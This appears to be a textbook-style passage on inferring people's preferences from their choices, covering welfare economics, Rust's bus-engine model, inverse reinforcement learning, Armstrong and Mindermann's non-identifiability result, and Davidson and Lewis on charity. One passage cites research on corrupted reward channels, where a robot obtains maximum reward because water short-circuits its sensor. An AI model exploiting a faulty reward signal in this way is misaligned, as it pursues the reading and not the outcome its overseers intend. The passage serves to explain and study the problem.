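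Suppose a shop wants to send the knitter a dress pattern as a gift and knows only her four choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) argue that the shop can use her choices without explaining them. They call x unambiguously chosen over y if she never takes y when x is available. By this definition, x is unambiguously chosen over y, and y over z. But she takes z when only x and z are on offer and x when all three are, so x and z are not comparable.

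This relation can therefore be intransitive, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that it never forms a cycle if we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. If the shop can send any of the three patterns, it should send x. If it has only x and z, neither is unambiguously better. Also, nothing in a set counts as better than an option the person chooses from it. Bernheim and Rangel show that no other relation with this property can distinguish between more options.

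Bernheim and Rangel would set aside choices made by people who had misunderstood their options, using evidence such as tests of what those people knew. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, and nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. The four choices alone don't show whether the knitter overlooked x when she took z, but if the shop learned that she had, it could ignore that choice and rank x above z.

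In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) argue that we have to assume something about why people are inconsistent before we can infer what is good for them. For example, someone might always look at options a, b and c in alphabetical order. On Mondays he takes c whenever he can, and otherwise a. On Fridays he takes a whenever he can, and otherwise c. By Bernheim and Rangel's standard, we can't compare a and c.

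Now assume that he is a satisficer who takes the best available option if none is good enough. On Mondays he passes over a and b to reach c, so neither a nor b is good enough and c is better than both. When he has only a and b to choose from on a Monday, he takes a, which must be the better of the two unsatisfactory options. His complete ranking must therefore be c, a, b, although the comparison was ambiguous without the satisficing assumption. On Fridays he stops at a because his standards are lower.

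It can also reverse a comparison that seemed clear. Suppose someone ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. She puts b above a both times, so Bernheim and Rangel's approach would favour b. Rubinstein and Salant assume that when she wrongly reverses two options, she also reverses everything between them. If her true ranking is c, a, b, d, her first answer swaps a and b, and her second reverses the whole list. The only other true ranking that fits both answers is d, a, b, c, which also puts a above b.

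For instance, a true ranking that began d, b, a would not work. Her first answer puts a above d, so that answer would have to reverse the order of all three, but it leaves b above a. The other rankings with b above a fail in similar ways.

Rubinstein and Salant's method gives more definite answers. They point out that Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks fewer options as we observe more behaviour, since one contrary choice is enough to make a comparison ambiguous. They also stress that the data can refute their own assumptions. For example, on a Monday, a satisficer who couldn't go back to earlier options would choose b over a. But this safeguard can fail, as it did with the ponchos, where no choices from the 16 sets could have refuted the attention-filter model. Under the overwhelming-choice model, the knitter might like x least and take it only because it hides the others. The shop would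 then be wrong to send her x, even though nobody had overruled any of her choices.

### Types of people in a crowd

A shop may know only how many people bought each dress, not who chose what on each visit. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) studies what such totals can reveal about a population that mixes behavioural types, such as people who consider every option and people who consider only one.

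Suppose that everybody likes x best, then y, then z, and that the shop knows this. Some customers consider all three dresses, some consider two picked at random and some consider only one. Those who consider three always buy x. Those who consider two buy x two thirds of the time and y one third of the time, and those who consider one are equally likely to buy any of them. If the shares of customers who consider one, two and three dresses are *a*, *b* and *c*, and 70% of customers buy x, 20% buy y and 10% buy z, then

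$$c + \tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{3}a = 0.7, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{3}a = 0.2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}a = 0.1$$

Only people who consider a single dress ever buy z, so *a* is 30%. It follows that *b* is 30% and *c* is 40%.

Kops and colleagues show that whether such equations have a unique solution depends on which types of people might buy which dresses. The solution can be unique only if the shop can pair each type with a different dress that the type might buy. If there is exactly one such pairing, the solution is always unique, and if there are several, it is unique except in rare coincidences. Here the only possible pairing matches people who consider three dresses with x, people who consider two with y and people who consider one with z, so the solution is unique.

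But the shop also needs to know how often each type buys each dress. Suppose x is in the window, so people who consider only one dress see x two thirds of the time, and y and z one sixth of the time each. The same sales would then mean that 60% of customers consider one dress, 30% consider two and 10% consider all three.

The shop can avoid assuming these frequencies if it can link each customer's purchases on three occasions (two are not enough). Kops and colleagues prove that it can then usually work out both the share of each type and how often each type buys each dress. The types must differ enough in what they might buy, and for a customer of a given type, one purchase must not affect the next.

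Even unlimited sales records can't distinguish types of customer who always buy the same thing. A customer who looks at every dress and likes x best will buy x every time, and so will one who never notices anything else. To tell them apart, the shop would have to change something, such as by moving x out of the window.

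## Replacing bus engines: inferring preferences from decisions over time

Harold Zurcher managed maintenance of the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided whether each bus should keep its engine or get a freshly rebuilt one. Unlike a knitter's choice of dress, these decisions changed what he had to deal with later, because a rebuilt engine is expensive but saves on repairs for years. His decisions therefore depended on how much he cared about the future, as well as on what he thought repairs and breakdowns would cost. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, the economist John Rust (1987) tried to infer those costs from his decisions.

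### Ten years of engine replacements

Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and repair diaries for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. He had replaced engines after about 216,000 miles on average, but some lasted only 82,000 miles and others 387,000. Rust concentrated on the 104 most recently bought buses, which gave 8,156 monthly decisions. Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses of this group about 57,600 miles sooner than in those from 1975, even though each replacement cost more ($9,499 rather than $7,513).

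In Rust's model, the state *s* is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles. The two actions are keep and replace. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) gives the value to Zurcher of taking action *a* in state *s*, which here is always a cost. If he keeps the engine, he pays that month's running costs, including the goodwill he thinks the company loses when a bus breaks down. If he replaces it, he pays for the replacement and the running costs of a fresh engine. Rust had no separate data on repairs or goodwill, so he could infer only how much their total rose with mileage.

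The discount factor β says how much a reward next month counts compared with the same reward now. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the softmax rule.) At zero, Zurcher would be completely myopic. If *V*(*s*) is the most he can expect from state *s* onwards, and *s*′ is next month's state, then

$$V(s)=\max_a\big[r(s,a)+\beta\,E[V(s')\mid s,a]\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It turns an endless series of decisions into one decision at a time. For each action, Zurcher adds this month's reward to the discounted value of the situation that action leads to, then compares the totals.

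A Zurcher who followed this equation exactly would replace every engine of the same type at the same mileage, and the real one didn't. Rust assumed that he knew things the records left out, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or that the workshop was full. The model therefore adds a random amount to the reward for each action, which Zurcher sees and the observer doesn't. As with the random errors in the guessing games, a suitable distribution for these amounts leads to the softmax rule, here in units that make the scale 1:

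$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\,E[V(s')\mid s,a]$$

*V*(*s*) is now an average over the unseen amounts, and equals the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. A computer can take a trial cost function, solve these equations, and calculate how probable Zurcher's actual decisions would have been under it. It then adjusts the costs until those decisions are as probable as possible.

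Rust set the monthly discount factor at 0.9999 and assumed that running costs rise linearly with mileage. The estimated cost of replacing an engine in the newer buses is then 11.7 units. The actual price was $9,499, so a unit is worth about $810, and every 5,000 miles adds about $3.90 (Rust gives $3.75) to monthly running costs. For the 1975 buses, the figure is $1.70. This would explain the puzzle, because Zurcher seems to have thought that running costs rose more than twice as fast in the newer buses.

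### How far ahead he looked

Rust also fitted the model with β set to zero, and it fitted worse. If Zurcher had been myopic, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for the newer buses and 5% for the 1975 ones. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2021) reprocessed the raw data for the 1975 buses and got 8%, apparently because about ten monthly records moved to a different mileage step. The paper's replication archive covers all six of Rust's main tests and reports essentially the same probabilities as Rust's original paper.

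The assumed shape of the cost function matters much more than these ten records. This table gives the logarithm of the probability of Zurcher's decisions for all 104 buses, so a number closer to zero is a better fit:

| How running costs depend on mileage | β = 0.9999 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 |
| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| Any shape at all | −261.6 | −261.6 |

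The evidence that Zurcher looked ahead comes almost entirely from assuming a simple cost function. If the cost function can take any form, a model in which he ignores the future fits the records exactly as well as one in which he plans ahead.

Rust rejected myopia partly because it implies that running costs rise implausibly fast with mileage. A myopic manager replaces an engine only if the new one pays for itself within the month. For the myopic model to explain the replacements in the 1975 buses, monthly running costs would have to rise by about $70 for every 5,000 miles, so a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost over $4,200 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine. Rust also showed Zurcher several curves of how the chance of replacement might rise with mileage. Zurcher picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8%, which came from the patient model with simple cost functions,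 and said that maintenance costs rise very slowly. This is good evidence, but it comes from Zurcher's answers rather than his replacement decisions.

The choice of β affects predictions too. For the 1975 buses, the patient and myopic models predict the same number of replacements at the actual price of parts, $4,343. At lower prices the myopic model predicts more replacements than the patient one, and at higher prices it predicts fewer. The price had hardly changed in ten years, so the past number of replacements couldn't show which model was right.

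### Why the policy does not fix the reward

Even if we had unlimited records and knew Zurcher's policy exactly, we would have only 90 replacement probabilities, one for each mileage step. But the reward function has 180 numbers, one for each action at each step, and we don't know β either.

In fact, one reward function always fits:

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

With this reward, the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the logarithm of their sum is zero. *V* is therefore zero everywhere, and Zurcher has nothing to gain or lose in the future. The softmax rule then returns the original policy for any β. Rawat and Rust use this to show that a perfect fit proves little.

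There are infinitely many others. For any function *V* and any discount factor, this reward fits as well:

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\beta\,E[V(s')\mid s,a]$$

When we add the discounted future to this month's reward, the last term cancels, leaving log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*). Since *V*(*s*) is the same for both actions, it doesn't change the choice between them.

Take a high mileage at which Zurcher replaces the engine with a probability of 0.2. If he keeps it, the bus will still have a worn engine next month, and if he replaces it, the bus will have a fresh one. Let β be 0.9, which is low for a month but makes the arithmetic easier to follow. In what we can call the log-probability reward, *V* is zero for both kinds of engine. In the investment reward, *V* is zero for a worn engine and 2.3 for a fresh one:

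| Reward function | Action | This month | Discounted future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | keep | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Log-probability | replace | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Investment | keep | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Investment | replace | −3.68 | 2.07 | −1.61 |

The totals are the same, so both rewards give a 20% chance of replacement. Suppose the city then announces that it will scrap this bus at the end of the month. The future no longer depends on what Zurcher does, so only this month's rewards matter. The log-probability reward still gives a 20% chance of replacement, but the investment reward now gives 3%. Most people would find the second prediction far more believable, but they would be relying on their knowledge of maintenance managers, since the old records fit both rewards.

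### What has to be added

One remedy is to assume that we know the reward for one action in every state. V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used this idea in 1993, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar analysed it further in 2002. Rust's model contains a version of it, because replacing an engine costs the same whatever its mileage. Suppose that Zurcher replaces worn engines 20% of the time and fresh ones 2% of the time. Replacing either costs the same and leads to the same future, so the difference in probability must come from the difference in what he gives up. The equations then imply that

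$$V(\text{fresh})-V(\text{worn})=\log\frac{0.2}{0.02}\approx 2.3$$

If we already know β and how mileage changes, this determines the investment reward up to a constant that doesn't affect his choices.

We can't test this assumption from the policy, because some running costs will fit any probabilities we observe, and it could easily be wrong. If a fresh engine had a trade-in value one unit higher than a worn one, the difference in *V* would be 3.3 instead of 2.3. The chance that Zurcher would replace the engine of the bus due for scrapping would then be about 1.3% instead of 3%.

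Stronger assumptions are easier to test. A straight-line cost function has far fewer unknowns than there are mileage steps, so it could have failed to fit. Rust compared it and several other simple shapes with a cost function of any shape, and he could not reject any of the simple shapes. He also tested the assumption that, given the mileage, the unseen influences in one month are unrelated to those in the month before. The data for the 1975 buses were consistent with this assumption, but the data for the newer buses clearly contradicted it, perhaps because some buses were persistently worse than others.

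To learn the discount factor, we can look for something that affects future rewards but not this month's. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. For example, two buses may have the same mileage and running costs, but one will soon move to a much longer route. A myopic Zurcher would treat them alike, while a patient one might not. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord proved in 2020 that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor if beliefs are correct. A single comparison can't show whether the restriction holds. If the bus moving to the longer route is also harder to maintain this month, we could mistake a reaction to present costs for patience. With several such comparisons, we can at least check whether they imply the same discount factor.

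To use these methods, researchers also need to know what Zurcher expected to happen. Rust assumed that he had correct beliefs about mileage, and estimated them from odometer readings. In a typical month, a 1975 bus had about a 39% chance of staying in the same 5,000-mile step, a 60% chance of moving up one and a 1% chance of moving up two. Researchers can use the readings to check whether these figures are right, but not whether Zurcher believed them.

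Suppose he wrongly thought half of all rebuilt engines were no better than worn ones. (He actually told Rust that they were as good as new.) The future benefit of replacing an engine would then look half as large to him, so the immediate cost must be smaller to explain the same 20%. He would replace the engine of the bus due for scrapping about 8% of the time, while an observer who assumed his beliefs were correct would predict 3%. The tennis researchers could infer beliefs because they already knew what the players wanted. Inferring beliefs and preferences together is harder. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, cite a 2021 result by An and colleagues that recovers both from decisions over time, using exclusion restrictions and enough variation in choice probabilities.

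We could also watch the same person in more than one environment. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. For example, if Zurcher's chance of replacing an engine fell from 20% to 3% when the bus was due for scrapping, the log-probability reward would be wrong, and the size of the fall would show how much he valued a fresh engine in the future. But this works only if his reward stays the same. His boss may have told him not to waste money on old buses, and the fall would then reflect a new penalty for disobeying. A third environment could reveal this change, because a single reward function might not fit his behaviour in all three.

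Some predictions are possible even when the reward isn't identified. Suppose we know β and the city adds a known amount, in the model's units, to the reward for replacing an engine. Every reward function that fitted the old policy will predict the same response, as long as mileage changes in the same way as before. But scrapping the bus changes what each action leads to, so the predictions differ. Rawat and Rust also cite practical successes, such as a 2006 study in which Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave.

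### Three readings of the softmax rule

So far, the random part of Zurcher's choices has represented good reasons that the records don't show, and on this reading he always takes the best action. Models of the guessing games used the same formula to represent mistakes. Rust objected to adding errors to a model of an optimising agent, because the agent would then randomly depart from the optimum it is supposed to follow. That is a good objection to calling such a model optimal, but people do make mistakes.

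The two readings lead to opposite advice. Suppose the city orders Zurcher to keep every engine for one month at the mileage where he usually replaces 20% of them. The order makes him worse off by an average of 0.22 units per bus if he had good reasons for those replacements, and better off by 0.28 if they were mistakes.

The readings can also lead to different inferred rewards. Someone with unseen reasons benefits from having two actions that look equally good, because on any given day one of them will suit him better. In the model, having both is worth 0.69 units more than having only one. For someone who makes mistakes, the second action adds nothing. Rawat and Rust find the mistake reading in Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (2007), an early AI method that leaves out this extra value when it calculates the value of future decisions.

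On a third reading, choices vary because information is expensive. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that a version of the softmax rule describes someone who decides how carefully to examine her options. Economists call this rational inattention. The person starts with prior beliefs about what each option is worth, and pays λ for each unit by which she reduces her uncertainty. If the options turn out to be worth *v*, she chooses option *j* with probability

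$$P_j(v)=\frac{P_j^0\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}{\sum_k P_k^0\,e^{v_k/\lambda}}$$

Here *P*⁰ is how often she expects to choose each option before she has looked into this case. It depends on her prior beliefs.

Suppose a mechanic has to pay for inspections and expects to replace only 5% of engines. If λ is 1 and replacing a particular engine would be 2 units better than keeping it, he replaces it with a probability of only 28%, because he usually doesn't look closely enough to see that it needs replacing. The ordinary softmax rule would give 88%. An observer who saw 28% and used the ordinary rule would conclude that the mechanic considered replacement almost one unit worse, when it was two units better. If inspections are expensive enough, he may never replace an engine.

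Kristensen and Zhu worked out in November 2026 what an observer can recover when people choose in this way. Take people looking for a flat. They know the rent, but have to visit to find out about the noise. The researcher sees which flat each person chose, the rents, the noise levels, and characteristics that affect how easily people can gather information. With at least three options, enough variation in the data, and a fixed zero and unit for the payoffs, the results are as follows:

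| What the researcher wants to know | If people differ only in recorded ways | If they also differ in unrecorded ways |
|---|---|---|
| How noise affects the payoff | Identified, even if people's prior beliefs are wrong and unknown | Identified in the same way |
| The cost of information | Identified in the same way | Identified if part of it is already known |
| How rent affects the payoff | Identified if prior beliefs are known, otherwise only with strong restrictions | Identified with strong restrictions, if prior beliefs are largely known or close to the truth |
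| Prior beliefs | Identified once the rest is | Not identified in general |

The effect of rent is harder to recover than the effect of noise because people know the rent from the start. Rent therefore affects which flats they investigate, and that choice also depends on what they expect to find there. The researcher also has to know in advance which characteristics people already know about and which they have to discover, since Kristensen and Zhu know of no method for inferring this from choices alone.

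These results are for one-off decisions, so they don't show how to analyse Zurcher's monthly ones. He would have learned about an engine over time, and Rawat and Rust point out that the model's state would then have to include his beliefs about the engine as well as its mileage.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In 1987 Rust described his work as the inverse of the familiar operations research problem of finding the best replacement policy for given costs. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought a similar idea to AI in 2000. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, but it is hard to write one that captures everything people care about in a task such as driving. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from examples of people doing the task. Ng and Russell also hoped it would help explain how people and animals learn.

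Ng and Russell already recognised that many rewards fit the same policy, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). For example, if every action always earns zero, any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by a clear margin. This works less well when the expert makes mistakes or cares about something the model leaves out.

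Brian Ziebart and colleagues chose differently, looking for the most random policy that matched the expert on average in certain respects, such as how much of a journey was on fast roads. Rawat and Rust show that this leads to the same softmax rule and Bellman equation as Rust's bus model, though Ziebart's group derived them without assuming any unseen reasons for the choices. In an early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes outside its training data.

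Economists usually want to predict what people will do after something changes, such as a tax. Many AI researchers want a machine that performs a task well. If the machine will work only in the environment where they watched the expert, any reward that fits the expert's behaviour will do, but that may not hold if the environment changes. In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk by imitation, then disabled two of its legs. A reward that mixed up the goal with how the robot's body had originally moved was useless for the damaged robot. The robot learned to crawl when they used a method that tried to separate the two. That method is guaranteed to work only under strong assumptions, including that the results of actions aren't random and that the reward doesn't depend on the action itself.

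The two fields have recently begun to use each other's solutions. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) adapted the method for readers of fiction published in instalments, who decide after each episode whether to continue. Here the reward clearly does depend on the action. They solved this problem by assuming that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on, much as economists fix the reward for one action.

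None of these remedies shows how well a person turns a reward into a policy. Rawat and Rust note that there has been little work on inferring the rewards of bounded agents, or on telling whether someone settled for a poor option because of false beliefs or because working out the best one was too hard.

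## A fully known pattern of behaviour: why any preference can be made to fit

Every method for inferring Zurcher's costs assumed something about how he turned them into decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without any such assumption. They otherwise made the task as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation and what each action would lead to, so watching her for longer would add nothing. The observer only doesn't know how rational she is.

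### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into her policy, including her skills, biases and mistakes. Mathematically, a planner *p* is a function that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

$$p(R)=\pi$$

Suppose that a woman takes tea whenever she can have either tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit:

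| | Her planner | Value of tea | Value of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | takes the drink with the higher value | 1 | 0 |
| Minimiser | takes the drink with the lower value | −1 | 0 |
| Creature of habit | takes tea whatever the values are | anything | anything |

The maximiser likes tea, the minimiser hates it but makes the wrong choice every time, and the creature of habit may like either drink or neither.

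We can prove the general result using only the creature of habit. For any policy π and reward function *R*, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function we give it. Then *p*(*R*) = π, so *R* fits. This holds for every *R*, so knowing everything an agent would do doesn't rule out any reward function, which means her reward function isn't even partially identified.

Seeing her in more environments doesn't help. Two environments could reveal Zurcher's reward function, but only because we assumed that he followed the softmax rule in both. If the woman switches to coffee whenever tea costs more than $5, the creature of habit simply has that habit too. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are part of her behaviour. If she says she likes tea, the minimiser may be as bad at describing her tastes as she is at satisfying them. (All this comes on top of the ambiguity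 in the bus records, which remains even when the observer knows the planner.)

### Choosing for someone whose aims are unknown

Now suppose a machine has to choose the woman's drinks for ten days. She values one drink at 1 and the other at 0, but the machine has no information about which she prefers. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done, which here is the number of wrong drinks it serves. If it serves tea on seven days and coffee on three, its regret is 3 if she prefers tea and 7 if she prefers coffee. However it divides the ten days, the two possible regrets add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5, which is half the worst possible regret.

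Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a general version of this for machines that can't trust their reward readings. One of their examples is a house robot that gets the maximum reading in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and pair each reward function *R* with its reverse, 1 − *R*. If a policy earns a total of *G* over *t* steps under *R*, it earns *t* − *G* under the reverse. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under *R*. The highest possible total under the reverse is then *t* − *m*, and the policy's two regrets add up to

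$$(M-G)+\big[(t-m)-(t-G)\big]=M-m$$

At least one of them is therefore half of *M* − *m* or more. If we choose the *R* for which *M* − *m* is largest, *M* − *m* is the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. So whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to people, because an unknown planner can distort the evidence about someone's reward function just as a faulty sensor can. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the AI conference that published their paper, thought this part added little to the earlier theorem and advised them to emphasise their simplicity results instead.

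The bound also applies only to the worst case. If the machine had reason to think it 90% likely that the woman prefers tea, it could serve tea every day and expect to get nine drinks out of ten right. It needs some way to decide which explanations are more probable. Scientists who face many theories that fit the same data often favour the simplest, a preference called Occam's razor.

### Why the simplest explanation may be a bad one

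Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.

A program that reproduced everything a real person would do would be very long. But once we have such a program for her policy π, we can turn it into an explanation with very little extra code. Armstrong and Mindermann give three examples, which they call degenerate:

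- **The creature of habit** values everything at zero, and her planner runs π. We only have to add the zero and an instruction to ignore it.
- **The dutiful maximiser** gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward. We have to add a comparison with π and a short loop that finds the largest number.
- **The contrary minimiser** gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. This adds little more than a change of sign in two places.

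One explanation of a person's behaviour is that she always does what best satisfies her preferences. Another is that she has the opposite preferences and always does what satisfies them least. A machine can't learn from either explanation what would help her.

No explanation is much shorter than these degenerate ones. Suppose the shortest explanation of any kind takes a million bits. Running its planner on its reward function gives π, so a program for π needs at most a million bits plus a few for that instruction. Turning π into one of the degenerate explanations takes a few more. If these additions add up to 200 bits, each degenerate explanation takes at most 1,000,200 bits, which is no more than 200 bits longer than the shortest explanation.

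A fourth explanation starts from the sensible one, whatever that is. Let *p* and *R* be the planner and reward function that we would accept as a fair account of the person. Let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward it receives and then does what *p* would do. If we give it −*R*, the two reversals cancel:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

The sensible account of a mother's behaviour may be that she loves her children and fears pain. The same behaviour also fits an account of about the same length, in which she hates her children, longs for pain and consistently acts against her own preferences.

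Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the creature of habit, since her planner takes no longer to run than π. Nor does requiring a simple reward function, since hers is as simple as possible. Requiring a simple planner doesn't exclude the dutiful maximiser, whose planner is as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex also fails, because we could describe the woman as a creature of habit in some situations and a dutiful maximiser in others, in whatever proportion made their complexity equal.

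### What is proved and what is conjectured

These results hold if the programming language can express steps like reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a few symbols. Without this condition, someone could design a language in which "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes an enormous program. Switching languages changes the length of every program by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but one that had a one-symbol name for the right answer would only help someone who already knew the answer.

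A more serious limitation is that an explanation close in length to the shortest may still be far less probable. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so one that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. If the sensible explanation were the shortest and the degenerate ones took 200 bits more, they would be decisively rejected under Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible explanation to be considerably longer than the degenerate ones, a claim they call a conjecture and support with informal arguments.

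One argument is that a sensible explanation has to separate preference from bias in every choice a person makes. Elster describes experiments in which people said whether they would buy various items at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, people with numbers in the top fifth would pay $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth $16. A person's policy includes what she would say after seeing any given number, but not what the keyboard is really worth to her. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so the policy seems to leave a great deal for a sensible explanation to settle. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that many people have looked for a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour and nobody has found one.

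These arguments show that a sensible explanation would be long, but any program for a person's policy would be long too. Perhaps people's behaviour comes from pursuing their aims clumsily, and the shortest program for it works by representing those aims and that clumsiness. The degenerate explanations would then have to contain this program too, and would be slightly longer than the sensible one. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, state that the planner and reward function together contain strictly more information than the policy. But the difference could be small. For example, a room's dimensions of 3 metres by 4 give more information than its area of 12 square metres, but only three shapes with whole-number sides have that area. The conjecture could still be true, especially if the brain doesn't keep its aims separate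 from its ways of pursuing them.

Even if it is false, the reversed explanation remains. We may be able to change "highest" to "lowest" in the planner and swap the signs of the rewards without making the program any longer. If the program does get a few bits longer, that is only a weak reason to believe the woman likes tea, and the difference might disappear in another programming language.

### Looking inside the head, and knowing other people

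The observer in these results knows nothing about what happens in the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what this leaves out. Alice has a full house, and of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could be holding, only a pair of tens would beat her. But Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

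If Alice were a computer program, we could look at the code. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and bet if that was above half, or estimate it from Bob's manner and bet if it was below half. Knowing which would tell us her preference, provided that a variable called "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning, but the variables in a human brain have no labels.

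We could also see how Alice bets when she knows Bob's cards. If she bets only when she has the better hand, most people would conclude that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we assume she isn't trying to lose and mistakenly choosing the bets that win.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, even though people make such judgements about each other all the time and often agree. If people manage to infer each other's aims, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern which aims people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational.

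Gorman and Armstrong give some examples of such assumptions. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that a person's moral values matter more than their tastes. A third is that we should remove unconscious prejudices from someone's preferences before acting on them. We can collect evidence about whether people who shout are angry, although we need other assumptions to recognise anger. But no amount of evidence about what people do can settle whether we should remove prejudices from their preferences.

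Agreement shows that people share assumptions, but not that the assumptions are right. A whole society could be wrong about what some of its members want. But nobody has to doubt every assumption at once. Even a modest assumption, such as that people don't systematically choose what they hate, rules out the minimiser.

### Charity in Davidson and Lewis

Philosophers had already met a similar problem with beliefs and meanings. Suppose a stranger says a sentence in an unknown language whenever the sun is shining. The sentence may mean that the sun is shining, or it may mean that it is raining, in which case the stranger is wrong every time he says it. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter must therefore work out what people believe and what their sentences mean at the same time. Under his solution, the principle of charity, the interpreter looks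 for a theory on which the speaker is, by the interpreter's own standards, "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what he believes, wants and means. Lewis allows the interpreter to know all these facts, including what happens in Karl's brain, which is more than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows. The interpreter still needs principles to get from physics to desires, and two of Lewis's six matter most here:

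- **Rationalization** requires us to give Karl beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for what he does, so that his actions have the highest expected utility.
- **Charity** requires us to give him roughly the beliefs we would have had with his evidence, and basic values roughly like ours, though his upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.

Davidson's method begins with the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis thought this put too much emphasis on language, and preferred to work out the speaker's beliefs and desires from everything the speaker does before interpreting their words.

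Rationalization excludes the minimiser but not the dutiful maximiser, since everything she does is best by her own standard. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that any behaviour could trivially confirm Lewis's two principles. The dutiful maximiser supports this objection if Rationalization is applied alone. Charity excludes her, because the rest of us don't value following a complete list of our own actions for its own sake. Charity also excludes a creature of habit who values nothing.

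But then the interpretation depends on who is being charitable. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* points out that three interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would charitably interpret the same woman differently. It also raises a difficulty for Lewis and Davidson's mathematical derivation of beliefs and desires from preferences. An interpreter who starts with only physical facts doesn't yet know that she prefers tea to coffee, because a preference is itself a state of mind.

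Lewis declared that if anyone proved that two very different interpretations of Karl fitted all the principles perfectly, this would only show that we hadn't found all the principles. Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that something is missing, but they differ from Lewis over what it is. Lewis takes the principles from common sense, which in his view gives words like "desire" their meaning. Someone who said, without further explanation, that the woman always took tea because she hated it would therefore be misusing the word "hate". Armstrong and Mindermann compare inferring reward from behaviour to inferring what ought to be from what is, which the philosopher David Hume thought required extra assumptions.

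The difference hardly matters for tea, but it matters for a compulsive thief, Lewis's example of someone whom no interpretation may fit perfectly. We could say that he wants to steal, or that he wants to stop and can't. On Lewis's view, there may be no fact about which is right. Someone who wanted to help the thief would still have to choose, and would need a reason.

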